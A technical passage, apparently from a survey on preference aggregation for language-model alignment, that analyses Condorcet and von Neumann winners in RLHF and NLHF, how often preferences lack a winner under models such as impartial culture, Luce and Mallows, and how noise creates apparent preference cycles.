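| Never a response outside the top cycle (Smith consistency) | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |

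The first condition requires only that a win be worth at least as much as a draw and that a loss be worth less than a draw. The payoff need not rise with the size of the majority. The earlier two-step proof still applies. Always giving the Condorcet winner earns at least Ψ(1/2) against any opponent, and any other policy earns less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent who always gives the Condorcet winner.

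The second condition matters when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a win counts only as much as a draw, so Ψ(t) equals t up to one half and stays at one half after that. This meets the first condition but not the second. Now suppose three responses form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and a fourth gets 49% against each of them. Always giving the fourth response scores at least 0.49. Any response in the cycle averages 0.44 against an opponent who mixes the three equally, because its win counts only as a draw, while its loss still counts as a loss. So the solution is always to give the fourth response, even though it loses to every other one.

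Under the third condition, one response's gain over a draw equals its rival's loss, so the game is again symmetric. The function Ψ(t) = t² meets the second condition but not this one. Suppose the three responses in the cycle each beat three further responses 51% of the time, and those three form a second cycle of two-thirds majorities. With squared payoffs, the solution gives the three weaker responses a combined probability of about 23%, while the ordinary von Neumann winner gives them none.

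The log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), meets all three conditions, so the theorem still holds with it. It changes the probabilities inside a cycle, but usually not by much. In the earlier cycle with win rates of 60%, 70% and 55%, the probabilities change from 57%, 14% and 29% to 58%, 14% and 28%.

One might want the policy to match the proportions in which people prefer the responses, so that if 51% prefer a to b, the model gives a 51% of the time and b 49%. For preferences that follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores r(y), the natural extension is to give each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ makes this target the only solution in every such case. They find a payoff that does, but it depends on the total number of possible responses, which is enormous and unknown for a language model.

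This impossibility result covers games without a KL penalty. If the payoff is the log-odds and preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, the advantage of y over an opponent is r(y) minus the opponent's average score. This average is the same for every y, so it drops out of the equilibrium condition, and the penalized equilibrium is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). With a uniform reference and τ = 1, this is exactly the target. Developers who want a model to reflect a 51–49 split therefore need the penalty, because without it the model would always give the 51% response.

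### Errors in the learned preferences

Shi and colleagues also use their conditions to analyse learned preference models. A neural network that estimates P(a ≻ b) distorts the true preferences, much as Ψ does. The solution is still the Condorcet winner if the network predicts the direction of each majority correctly and gives one half when a response is compared with itself, however large its errors are otherwise. The two-step proof above uses only the contests that involve the Condorcet winner, so the network can be wrong about any contest between two other responses.

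Smith consistency also needs P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) to add up to one, and many networks do not ensure this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the usual design feeds both responses to a language model one after the other, so the estimate depends on which comes first. Shuffling the order in the training data reduces the problem but does not remove it. Querying the network in both orders and averaging the two estimates is a simple fix, but it takes twice as many queries.

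It is harder to say how often learned models get the majority right. In a test on summaries of online posts, Munos and colleagues trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with about 78% of the human ratings in a set of high-confidence test comparisons, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. The rater may have been in the minority in some of the disagreements, so the model could be wrong about the majority in well under 22% of comparisons. But if it gets the majority wrong in even one of a Condorcet winner's pairwise contests, that candidate no longer appears to be a Condorcet winner.

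### A near-tie can change the solution but costs little

As the earlier cycle showed, a few votes in one contest can move a third of the probability. Suppose again that option 1 beats option 2 by a margin of 0.2 and option 2 beats option 3 by 0.4. If option 1 gets 50.5% of the votes against option 3, the solution assigns all the probability to option 1. If it gets 49.5%, the solution assigns about 66% to option 1, 2% to option 2 and 33% to option 3.

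The equilibrium does not move smoothly when a contest crosses 50% and a Condorcet winner appears or disappears. Munos and colleagues list smooth movement under small changes in the population's makeup as an advantage of the equilibrium, and this holds in their example, where all the majorities are close to two thirds and none changes direction.

But getting this wrong makes little difference. If the true figure is 49.5% and the model still always gives option 1, an opponent that always gives option 3 wins by a margin of 0.01, or 50.5% of the votes to 49.5%, and no opponent can do better. If the model makes the opposite mistake and uses the mixture when option 1 is in fact the Condorcet winner, it loses to option 1 by a margin of only about 0.007.

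More generally, if every estimated margin is within ε of the true one, the von Neumann winner for the estimates never loses by more than ε on average. Its expected margin against any opponent is an average of individual margins, so estimation errors change it by at most ε. Small errors can therefore completely change which responses the model gives while hardly changing how many votes it gets. This is awkward for anyone who values randomizing because it protects minority preferences, since that protection can depend on a handful of votes. A count of cases with no Condorcet winner can also include many near-ties, so such counts need statistical tests.

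The bound is reassuring only if the errors are small everywhere. Training favors responses that do well under the preference model, so it tends to produce ones that the model overrates. These are likely to differ from the responses in the training data, which is one reason for the KL penalty.

The penalty also smooths out the jump. The table gives the probabilities of options 1, 2 and 3 for both versions of the contest, with a uniform reference:

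| | Option 1 gets 50.5% against option 3 | Option 1 gets 49.5% against option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact game | 100%, 0%, 0% | 66%, 2%, 33% |
| τ = 0.01 | 75%, 2%, 22% | 71%, 5%, 24% |
| τ = 0.1 | 50%, 32%, 19% | 49%, 32%, 19% |

At τ = 0.1 the two columns are almost the same, so the policy barely depends on whether there is a Condorcet winner. But when option 1 is the Condorcet winner, it beats the τ = 0.1 policy with about 53% of the votes. The penalty therefore weakens the guarantee several times more than the estimation error it smooths over does.

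### Training on planted cycles

Several research teams have deliberately put cycles into their training data to test how different methods handle them. Because the researchers added the cycles themselves, these experiments can't show how common cycles are.

In the cleanest test, Maura-Rivero and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. For each experiment, they invented a population of voters and generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and one voter and recording which colour that voter preferred. They trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, both with the KL penalty set to zero.

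| Population | Self-play | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two voters: red, green, blue; three voters: blue, red, green | Blue almost always | Red almost always |
| The same voters without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | Each colour about 33% of the time | Green every time |

In the first row, the theorem's prediction held for an actual neural network. Self-play found the Condorcet winner, but RLHF did not. The second row shows that RLHF missed it only because green was among the options.

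The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. In a cycle with equal margins, the von Neumann winner is the uniform distribution, and the self-play training also pushed towards uniformity by rewarding varied output and drawing one tenth of each batch evenly from the three colours. A cycle with unequal margins would have been a better test, because a model that had only learned to vary its answers would get the proportions wrong. The collapse of RLHF to green also depends on the absence of a penalty. The reward model gives the three colours almost the same score, but without a penalty, training can turn even a tiny difference into a complete preference for one colour. With a moderate penalty, RLHF would have stayed close to the reference model's proportions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty lessens the problem, but object that the result then depends on an unaligned pretrained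 model.

The experiment also made estimation easy. Self-play used no learned preference model, since the share of voters who preferred each colour in a pair came directly from the data. Each pair had nearly 700 comparisons. Real prompts have far more possible responses and far fewer comparisons for each.

Swamy and colleagues tested their method on continuous control, where a policy chooses a sequence of movements instead of text. They report that it learned more efficiently than methods with a reward model and stayed robust when preferences were intransitive or noisy. They also write that such preferences "frequently occur in practice" when human judgments are aggregated, but experiments on control tasks can't show whether that is true.

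Zhang and colleagues planted cycles to test a preference model instead of a policy. Their model represents each response as a list of numbers, in the simplest case an arrow in a plane. One response beats another if the second arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first, so three evenly spaced arrows form a cycle. With more numbers, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. It also needs to process each response only once, instead of once for every pair.

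They built the cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt where, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty, and labelled the winner of each pair accordingly. This gave four sets of 216 to 363 instances. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in every set, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% correctly.

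Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but three of the four are close to the best possible for any model that gives each response a single score. No ranking of three responses can agree with more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the highest possible accuracy is 66.7% if all three count. The test comparisons also came from the same dataset as the training ones, though from different pairs, so the perfect scores are better evidence that the model can represent cycles than that it can recognize them on new prompts. The planted preferences also need not be any person's actual preferences. The labels come from switching criteria between comparisons, and a person who weighed honesty against helpfulness the same way each time would not have produced a cycle.

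On ordinary preference data the advantage was smaller and less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The more flexible model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a base model of 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion. They then used the smaller models to fine-tune a language model for three rounds with their own method. The version trained with the more flexible model won 48% of its comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 44% for the version trained with Bradley–Terry. However, its answers were a fifth longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 38% compared with 42%.

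## What probability models predict about missing winners

Experiments with planted cycles don't measure how often preferences naturally lack a Condorcet winner. Social choice theorists have long studied this question with probability models. They assume a rule by which voters form their rankings, then calculate how often majority votes produce no Condorcet winner. Depending on the rule, the answer ranges from never to almost always, so the main task is to decide which rules resemble how people compare a language model's responses.

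### Voters who rank at random

In the simplest model, called impartial culture, each voter independently picks a ranking, with all possible rankings equally likely. Three options can be ranked in 6 ways, so with three voters there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations, few enough to count by hand.

With three voters, the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a needs at least two votes for each of these three results, or six in all. Each voter can supply at most two. A voter with the ranking abc, for example, supports a over b and b over c but opposes c over a. So every voter must supply exactly two votes, which only the rankings abc, bca and cab do, and each result must get exactly two. Since each of these rankings goes against a different result, the three voters must each hold a different one. They can do so in six ways, and the opposite cycle adds another six, so 12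 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, or 5.6%.

With more voters the figure rises towards a limit of about 8.8%, which Guilbaud first calculated in 1952. The limit would be 25% if the eight possible outcomes of the three contests were equally likely, since two of them are cycles. The cycles are less likely than the other outcomes because, as Harrison-Trainor (2020) explains in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, the contests are correlated. Every voter's ranking is consistent, so a voter who prefers a to b also prefers a to c two-thirds of the time. In a very large electorate, this raises the chance that a beats both rivals from 1/4 to 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or 30.4%. Any of the three options can be the winner, so the chance that there is a winner is three times as high, or 91.2%.

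More options make a missing winner much more likely. The table gives the chance of having no Condorcet winner, from figures by Gehrlein, Fishburn and others that Harrison-Trainor collected:

| Voters | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 6 options | 7 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
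| 7 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 31.8% | 35.9% |
| Limit for many voters | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 41.5% |

With ten options and many voters, the probability of having no Condorcet winner is 48.9%. In *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, Kim and Shin (2026) proved two results for odd numbers of voters. With at least three voters, each added option makes a Condorcet winner strictly less likely, and with at least three options, so does each added pair of voters. Kelly had conjectured both results in the 1970s.

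Few people think that voters behave like this. Brandl and colleagues call the model highly unrealistic and cite an argument by Regenwetter and co-authors that it considerably understates how often a winner exists. Gehrlein and Lepelley, in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, acknowledge that such models are often criticized, though researchers continue to use them. Liu and colleagues ran a simulation under a slightly different assumption, that every way of dividing a large population among the six rankings of three options is equally likely. About 6% of the divisions produced a cycle, compared with 8.8% under impartial culture.

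### Few labelers and many responses

An election usually has many voters and few candidates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Winning in the Limit* that RLHF often has relatively few labelers and many more possible responses. We can model this by keeping the number of labelers, m, fixed while the number of responses, n, grows.

Robert May proved in 1971 that under impartial culture, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as the number of alternatives, n, grows, for any panel of three or more labelers. For three labelers, the chance is approximately 2.78/√n when n is large.

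Imagine that each labeler gives every response a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the lowest scores first, which produces uniformly random rankings. Let response a have scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ from the three labelers. Labeler 1 ranks any particular rival above a with probability x₁, and likewise for the other two. The rival beats a if at least two labelers rank it higher. When the scores are small, the probability of this is about

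q = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

Once a's scores are fixed, its contests against different rivals are independent, so it wins all of them with probability about exp(−nq). Response a has a reasonable chance only if q is around 1/n or less, which is most likely to happen when all three scores are around 1/√n or less. With 10,000 responses, that means ranking roughly in the top hundred on all three lists. Three independent scores are all that small with probability on the order of n^(−3/2). Since any of the n responses could be the winner, the total probability of a winner is on the order of n × n^(−3/2), or 1/√n. Integrating exp(−nq) over the possible scores gives the constant factor, π^(3/2)/2 ≈ 2.78.

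The probability of a Condorcet winner falls slowly as the number of responses grows. With three labelers who rank at random, it is about 26% for 100 responses, 9% for 1,000 and 3% for 10,000.

For larger panels the exact rate remained unknown for about fifty years, until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, determined it for every odd m. The reasoning is similar. A rival now needs ⌈m/2⌉ labelers on its side (m/2 rounded up), so a response must score around n^(−1/⌈m/2⌉) or less with all m labelers, and the chance that some response is the winner falls as

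n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉).

This is n^(−1/2) for three labelers, n^(−2/3) for five and n^(−3/4) for seven. For an even number of labelers, the formula gives 1/n, which declines faster because a single tie is enough to prevent a strict winner.

### Responses of unequal quality

All of this assumes that no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues extended the result to the Luce model, in which some responses can be better than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, they come first with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. When all the weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture.

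Liu and colleagues prove that if all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors. They note that this happens even when one response has a much larger weight than the others and so looks like the winner.

The proof treats each labeler's ranking as a race. Every response gets a random finishing time from an exponential distribution, responses with larger weights finish sooner on average, and the labeler ranks the responses in order of finish. This is equivalent to the Luce model, and it makes the finishing times of different responses independent.

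Now take a response y and list, for each labeler, all the responses that finish ahead of it. Write l for ⌈m/2⌉. Then y is the Condorcet winner exactly when no rival appears on l or more of the m lists. If l lists have lengths X₁, …, X_l and their members are scattered among n rivals, the expected number of rivals on all of them is roughly

X₁ × … × X_l / n^(l−1).

If the product of the lengths of the l longest lists is well above n^(l−1), those lists almost certainly share a rival, and y is not the winner. If the product is smaller, y must have finished near the front in nearly every race, which has probability about n^(−m/l). Summing over all the responses multiplies this by n, which gives the upper bound. Bounded weights raise the probability of an early finish by at most a constant factor, so they do not affect the rate.

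For the lower bound, Liu and colleagues consider the cases where y finishes so early in every race that each rival has at most a 1/(2n) chance of beating it. These cases also have a probability of about n^(−m/l), and y wins in them with at least some fixed probability.

A minority of labelers can have arbitrary rankings, as long as these are independent of the other labelers' rankings. The chance of a winner still goes to zero with one such labeler in a panel of five, or three in a panel of nine.

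However, the theorem describes a limit, and its explicit upper bound on the probability of a winner is very loose. With three labelers and equal weights, the bound stays above one, and is therefore uninformative, until there are around 10³⁰ responses. The exact figures for random rankings show that winners are already rare with far fewer responses. But for unequal weights, the theorem alone gives no useful estimate for a realistic number of responses.

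Liu and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, the probability that the responses contain at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. For an odd panel that ranks at random, this can be shown by dividing the responses into n/3 separate groups of three. Each group forms a cycle with a probability of at least 1/18 (the 5.6% above), and the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them does is at most (17/18)^(n/3). With 300 responses, this bound is about 0.3%.

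With 300 responses and three labelers, the preferences almost certainly contain a cycle, but there is still a Condorcet winner about 15% of the time. Cycles among the losing responses do not affect the von Neumann winner, so the theorem about cycles is a poor guide to how often the ideal policy has to randomize.

### A panel without a winner, a population with one

Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF is likely to produce varied responses, because a Condorcet winner is unlikely when there are many responses. That conclusion depends on whose preferences are used to determine the majorities.

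In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j with probability

P(i ≻ j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights. If the weights are all different, the response with the largest weight beats every other, so the population has a Condorcet winner. A panel of m people drawn from that population can still lack one, so this result is consistent with the theorem about missing winners, which concerns majorities within the panel.

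Suppose one response has weight 9 and 9,999 others each have weight 1. In the population, 90% of people prefer the favourite to any given rival. Yet a panel of three labelers has a Condorcet winner only about 3% of the time, and the favourite is that winner in well under 1% of panels. With 9,999 rivals, there is almost always at least one that two of the three labelers rank above the favourite.

Adding labelers quickly makes a missing Condorcet winner unlikely. In a panel of m labelers, the chance that at least half prefer a given rival to the favourite is no more than 0.6^m, so the chance that this happens for any of the 9,999 rivals is below 10,000 × 0.6^m. With 31 labelers this bound is about 0.1%, so the favourite is the Condorcet winner in more than 99% of panels.

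Closer contests need much larger panels. If a share ½ + δ of the population prefers the favourite to each rival, the chance that it fails to win with n responses and m labelers is at most n × exp(−2δ²m). For 10,000 responses and a 95% chance that the favourite wins, about 610 labelers are enough at 60% support, and about 61,000 at 51%. The number of responses matters far less, since the required panel size grows only with the logarithm of that number.

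So under the Luce model with distinct weights, the missing winners come from small panels and many nearly equal responses. Everything depends on which number grows:

| | Responses grow, labelers fixed | Labelers grow, responses fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | Chance of a winner falls to 0 | Chance falls to a limit: 91% for three responses, 51% for ten |
| Luce model, distinct weights | Falls to 0 if the weights stay within fixed bounds | Rises to 1 |

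Random rankings behave differently in the last column because the population is tied on every pair, so any majority in a panel of labelers comes from chance, however large the panel is. Pittel (2025) proved in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* that under impartial culture, as the numbers of voters and candidates both grow, the chance of a winner still goes to zero when the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of candidates. But in the underlying population every response is a weak Condorcet winner and every distribution over responses is a von Neumann winner, so the model gives no reason to prefer a mixture to a single response.

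This weakens any argument for randomizing that relies on either model. If NLHF used the preferences of the whole Luce population, its ideal policy without a penalty would always give the response with the largest weight. The policy would probably be a mixture if NLHF used only three people's votes, but that mixture would depend on which three people the developers asked.

Some populations have no Condorcet winner. Sauermann describes one in which each voter starts at a random point in a fixed circular list of options and ranks them in order from there. With options 1 to 4, the rankings are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123, each equally likely. Three-quarters of voters prefer 1 to 2, and the same share prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. A panel of three has a Condorcet winner only if at least two members hold the same ranking, which happens with probability (3n − 2)/n² for n options. That is 78% for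 three options and 28% for ten, compared with 94% and about 68% for random rankings. In this population, a larger panel is less likely to have a winner because its majority preferences are more likely to match the population's cycle.

Sauermann proves that no other distribution of independent rankings makes a winner rarer, for any odd number of voters. This refutes Gehrlein's claim that impartial culture is the worst case, so the figures for random rankings are not a safe upper limit on how often a winner can be missing.

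### What makes a winner likely

Some kinds of disagreement always produce a Condorcet winner. Suppose people care only about the length of a response, and each person has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If five labelers have ideals of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, and there is a response of each length, the 200-word response is the Condorcet winner. The labelers with ideals of 50, 100 and 200 words prefer it to any longer response, and those with ideals of 200, 400 and 800 words prefer it to any shorter one.

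Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this holds in general. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite option beats every other. This is true for any number of options, so the decline with n disappears. Labelers only have to see the responses as lying along the same scale. They can disagree about which response is best, as the five labelers above do, each with a different favourite.

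Labelers who also care about tone or caution may not fit on one scale, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig that used a spatial model of preferences common in political science. Among 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with fifty. When 15 voters rank three options at random, a Condorcet winner exists 92% of the time.

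A shared standard of quality has a similar effect to a shared scale if the panel is large enough. The Mallows model describes voters who all perceive the same underlying ranking, but with errors. The probability of a ranking falls by a constant factor for each swap of neighbouring options that separates it from the shared one. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that with a fixed number of options, the top option in the shared ranking becomes the Condorcet winner with probability tending to one as voters are added. This holds as long as there is some agreement, though weaker agreement means that more voters are needed to bring the probability close to one.

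A small panel reliably has a Condorcet winner only if one response is clearly better than the rest. Sauermann uses the example of a group of friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. The formula for random rankings suggests that they will almost never find a rental that no majority would swap for another. Groups of friends usually do find one, probably because some rentals are better than others. The best response needs more support when it has more rivals. Under the Luce model, a response with 93% support against each of three rivals is the Condorcet winner in at least 95% of three-person panels. With 99 rivals, it needs about 99% support against each to reach the same 95%.

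### Which assumptions fit a language model's responses

The limit of many responses is relevant to language models because they can produce a practically unlimited number of them, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers usually rank only a few responses to a prompt. Sets this small have a Condorcet winner in most cases, even under unfavourable assumptions. With four responses and three labelers, random rankings produce a winner 89% of the time, and Sauermann's theorem shows that no distribution of independent rankings can bring this below 62.5%.

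Near-equality is more plausible, because responses sampled from one model to one prompt often have similar content and quality, so many of the contests between them should be close. Small panels will then often lack a winner even when the population has one. But choosing the wrong side of a near-tie loses very few votes, as the earlier calculation of estimation error showed.

The Luce model's treatment of similar responses is harder to defend. It gives each response an independent finishing time in each labeler's race, so a labeler who ranks one response near the top is no more likely to do the same for a close paraphrase of it. Real labelers would tend to rank the two together, as Sauermann notes of similar holiday rentals. A thousand sampled responses may contain only five or six substantially different answers. Contests between those answers resemble contests among five or six options,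 and most of the remaining contests are between different wordings of the same answer. If the wordings of the best answer form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner is a mixture of those wordings, which doesn't help people who wanted a different answer.

The kind of prompt matters too. For a factual question or a programming task, labelers largely share a standard, so something like the Mallows model or a Luce model with very unequal weights seems reasonable. Correct responses should beat incorrect ones by large majorities, and if there is no Condorcet winner, the cause is probably near-ties among the correct responses.

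On a question of opinion, people probably fall into groups with fairly stable preferences, which neither random rankings nor a single set of weights describes well. If the answers lie along one scale, such as from cautious to permissive, there will be a Condorcet winner however deep the disagreement is, and so no randomization. A lasting mixture of different answers requires groups whose rankings rotate, as in Sauermann's circular list, and whose sizes are close enough for the majorities to form a cycle. These models do not show how common such groups are.

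## How to tell a missing winner from noise

Many researchers have looked for intransitive preferences in people, language models and votes. Their figures are hard to compare, partly because the researchers counted different things and partly because small samples produce cycles even when the underlying preferences have none.

### Four quantities

Most published figures are one of the following:

| Quantity | Definition |
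|---|---|
| Cyclic-triple share | The fraction of all sets of three options whose majorities form a cycle |
| Any-cycle share | The fraction of prompts with at least one cycle somewhere among the responses |
| Missing-winner share | The fraction of prompts with no Condorcet winner |
| Bradley–Terry misfit | The gap between the actual win rates and the closest ones that any set of scores can produce, even if no majority changes direction |

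Only the missing-winner share measures how often a von Neumann winner has to randomize. With three options and no ties, this share equals the cyclic-triple and any-cycle shares, because the only possible cycle involves all three options.

With more options, the shares can differ widely. Ten responses form 120 triples. If three responses form a cycle, each of them beats the other seven, and those seven have no cycles among them, only one triple (0.8%) is cyclic, but there is no Condorcet winner. If instead one response beats the other nine, and those nine form as many cyclic triples as possible, 30 triples (25%) are cyclic, but there is a Condorcet winner.

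Cyclic triples are popular because they are easy to count. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) credits the idea to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, who chose triples because every longer cycle contains a cyclic one. If a triple has no cycle, exactly one of its options beats the other two. An option with s wins plays that role in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

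In the earlier four-response matrix, y4 beats the other three responses, and each of those has one win. The formula therefore gives 4 − 3 = 1 cyclic triple.

Kendall and Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible. The coefficient is hard to compare between studies with different numbers of options because the largest possible share of cyclic triples falls towards a quarter as options are added (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Rank?*). A judge who makes 25% of triples cyclic therefore gets a coefficient of 0.5 with five options but only 0.09 with thirty.

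### What coin flips would produce

A judge who decides every comparison by flipping a fair coin serves as a baseline. With three options, the eight possible outcomes are equally likely and two of them are cycles, which gives the 25% of cyclic triples mentioned earlier. With n options, each option wins all its comparisons with probability 1/2^(n−1). Only one option can do so at a time, so these probabilities add, and the chance of no winner is 1 − n/2^(n−1).

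| Options | Cyclic triples | At least one cycle | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 88% | 69% |
| 10 | 25% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A judge with 12% cyclic triples is therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and coin-flipping, even though 88% of the triples have no cycle. A judge who always picks the first response would be expected to produce as many cycles as coin-flipping if the researchers randomize the order for each comparison.

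It does not apply to a panel whose members each have a consistent ranking. For a large panel with random rankings, the figure is the 8.8% given earlier.

The baseline also depends on which triples researchers include. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, treats a triple as untestable if one answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third comparison then can't complete a cycle. If every comparison were a coin flip, leaving out these triples would raise the cycle rate from 25% to 33%, because it removes two of the eight possible outcomes and keeps both cycles.

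Ties make an even bigger difference. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, counts 27 outcomes for three comparisons when the judge may declare ties. Only 13 are transitive, so a judge who chooses at random between a win, a loss and a tie would be intransitive 52% of the time. But most of the intransitive outcomes still leave at least one option unbeaten. If a ties with b, b ties with c, and a beats c, the judgments are intransitive, yet nothing beats a. Only two of the 27 outcomes (7%), the ordinary cycles, leave every option beaten. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the share of transitive triples was far lower when ties were allowed, so a figure means little unless the researchers report how they treated ties.

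### How noise makes cycles

Suppose the true majorities put a above b and b above c, with a also above c, and that researchers record each majority correctly with probability q, independently of the others. They can find a false cycle in two ways. They may get only the contest between a and c wrong, with probability q²(1 − q), or they may get that one right and both of the others wrong, with probability q(1 − q)². The total is

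q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

The value of q depends on how close the contests are and how many votes the researchers collect. The table gives the chance of a false cycle when all three majorities are the same size:

| Votes per pair | 55% majorities | 60% majorities | 70% majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 21% |
| 11 | 23% | 19% | 7% |
| 101 | 13% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,001 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

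With one vote per pair, even preferences with 70% majorities look almost as cyclic as coin flips.

Noise can also hide a real cycle. If the majorities do form a cycle, researchers see one only if they record all three correctly or all three incorrectly, which has probability 1 − 3q(1 − q). With one vote per pair and 55% majorities, a true cycle looks cyclic 25.75% of the time and a true order 24.75% of the time, so the votes hardly distinguish them. More votes make a correction possible. If a fraction f of triples are truly cyclic, the expected share that looks cyclic is

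q(1 − q) + f(1 − 4q(1 − q)).

With 101 votes per pair and 55% majorities, an observed share of 20% would mean that about 14% of triples are truly cyclic.

False alarms about a missing winner become more common as the number of responses grows, because the true winner has to beat every other response in the data. With five responses, 101 votes per pair and a true ranking in which 55% of voters prefer the higher-ranked response in every pair, the data would appear to have no winner 38% of the time.

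These figures overstate the false-cycle rate when options clearly differ in quality. In a Bradley–Terry model where 55% prefer a to b and 55% prefer b to c, about 60% prefer a to c. With 101 votes, this wider gap between a and c cuts the false-cycle rate from 13% to about 4%. More generally, Pokharel and colleagues prove that when Bradley–Terry scores are evenly spaced, nearly all false cycles involve options close together in the ranking, so the share of triples that are cyclic falls in proportion to 1/n² as the number of options n grows.

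They contrast this with data from language-model judges, where the cyclic-triple share stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew. But they varied the number by drawing random subsets of the same items. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the full set, so the expected share stays constant whatever process produced the judgments, including theirs. Researchers can therefore estimate the cyclic-triple share from a random sample of the items. The missing-winner share can't be estimated this way because it depends on how many responses are compared.

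All these calculations assume independent votes. Ten annotators who each judge a pair ten times provide less information about the population than a hundred who each judge it once. If the same consistent people judge all three pairs, false cycles are rarer than q(1 − q), as with the panel of random rankings.

### Failures of transitivity that leave a winner

Researchers often test a condition on the win rates instead of looking for a winner. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, sets out the weak version, already met in the first section, beside two stricter ones. Each applies when at least half of people prefer a to b and at least half prefer b to c:

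| Stochastic transitivity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak | P(a ≻ c) is at least one half |
| Moderate | P(a ≻ c) is at least the smaller of P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) |
| Strong | P(a ≻ c) is at least the larger of P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) |

The Bradley–Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which implies the moderate and weak forms. Without ties, the weak form guarantees a Condorcet winner because it rules out cycles. None of these implications holds in reverse. A Condorcet winner can exist when the weak form fails, because the losing options may form a cycle. For this reason, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) lists a total order, strong stochastic transitivity and the existence of a Condorcet winner as separate assumptions.

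Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, show how far apart these conditions can be. They split preferences into a part that comes from scores and a part that runs in a circle. For example, suppose the scores give a a margin of 0.2 over b, b a margin of 0.2 over c, and a a margin of 0.4 over c. Now add a circular part of size t, which helps a against b, b against c, and c against a. The margins become

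- a over b: 0.2 + t
- b over c: 0.2 + t
- a over c: 0.4 − t

The Bradley–Terry model generally stops fitting these three options as soon as t is above zero. Strong transitivity fails once t passes 0.1, but a remains the Condorcet winner until t reaches 0.4. At t = 0.3, 75% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer a to c. Strong transitivity fails by 20 percentage points, but the von Neumann winner still puts all its probability on a.

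Such patterns can arise even when judges all agree on the true values of the responses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models judges who agree in this way but find some differences harder to notice than others. In one example, a is the best response, b is second and c is worst. The flaw in c is obvious beside b but easy to miss beside a. About 60% of judges pick a over b, 88% pick b over c, and 60% pick a over c. All three majorities are correct, so a is the Condorcet winner, but strong transitivity fails and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first.

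### Testing against a Bradley–Terry model

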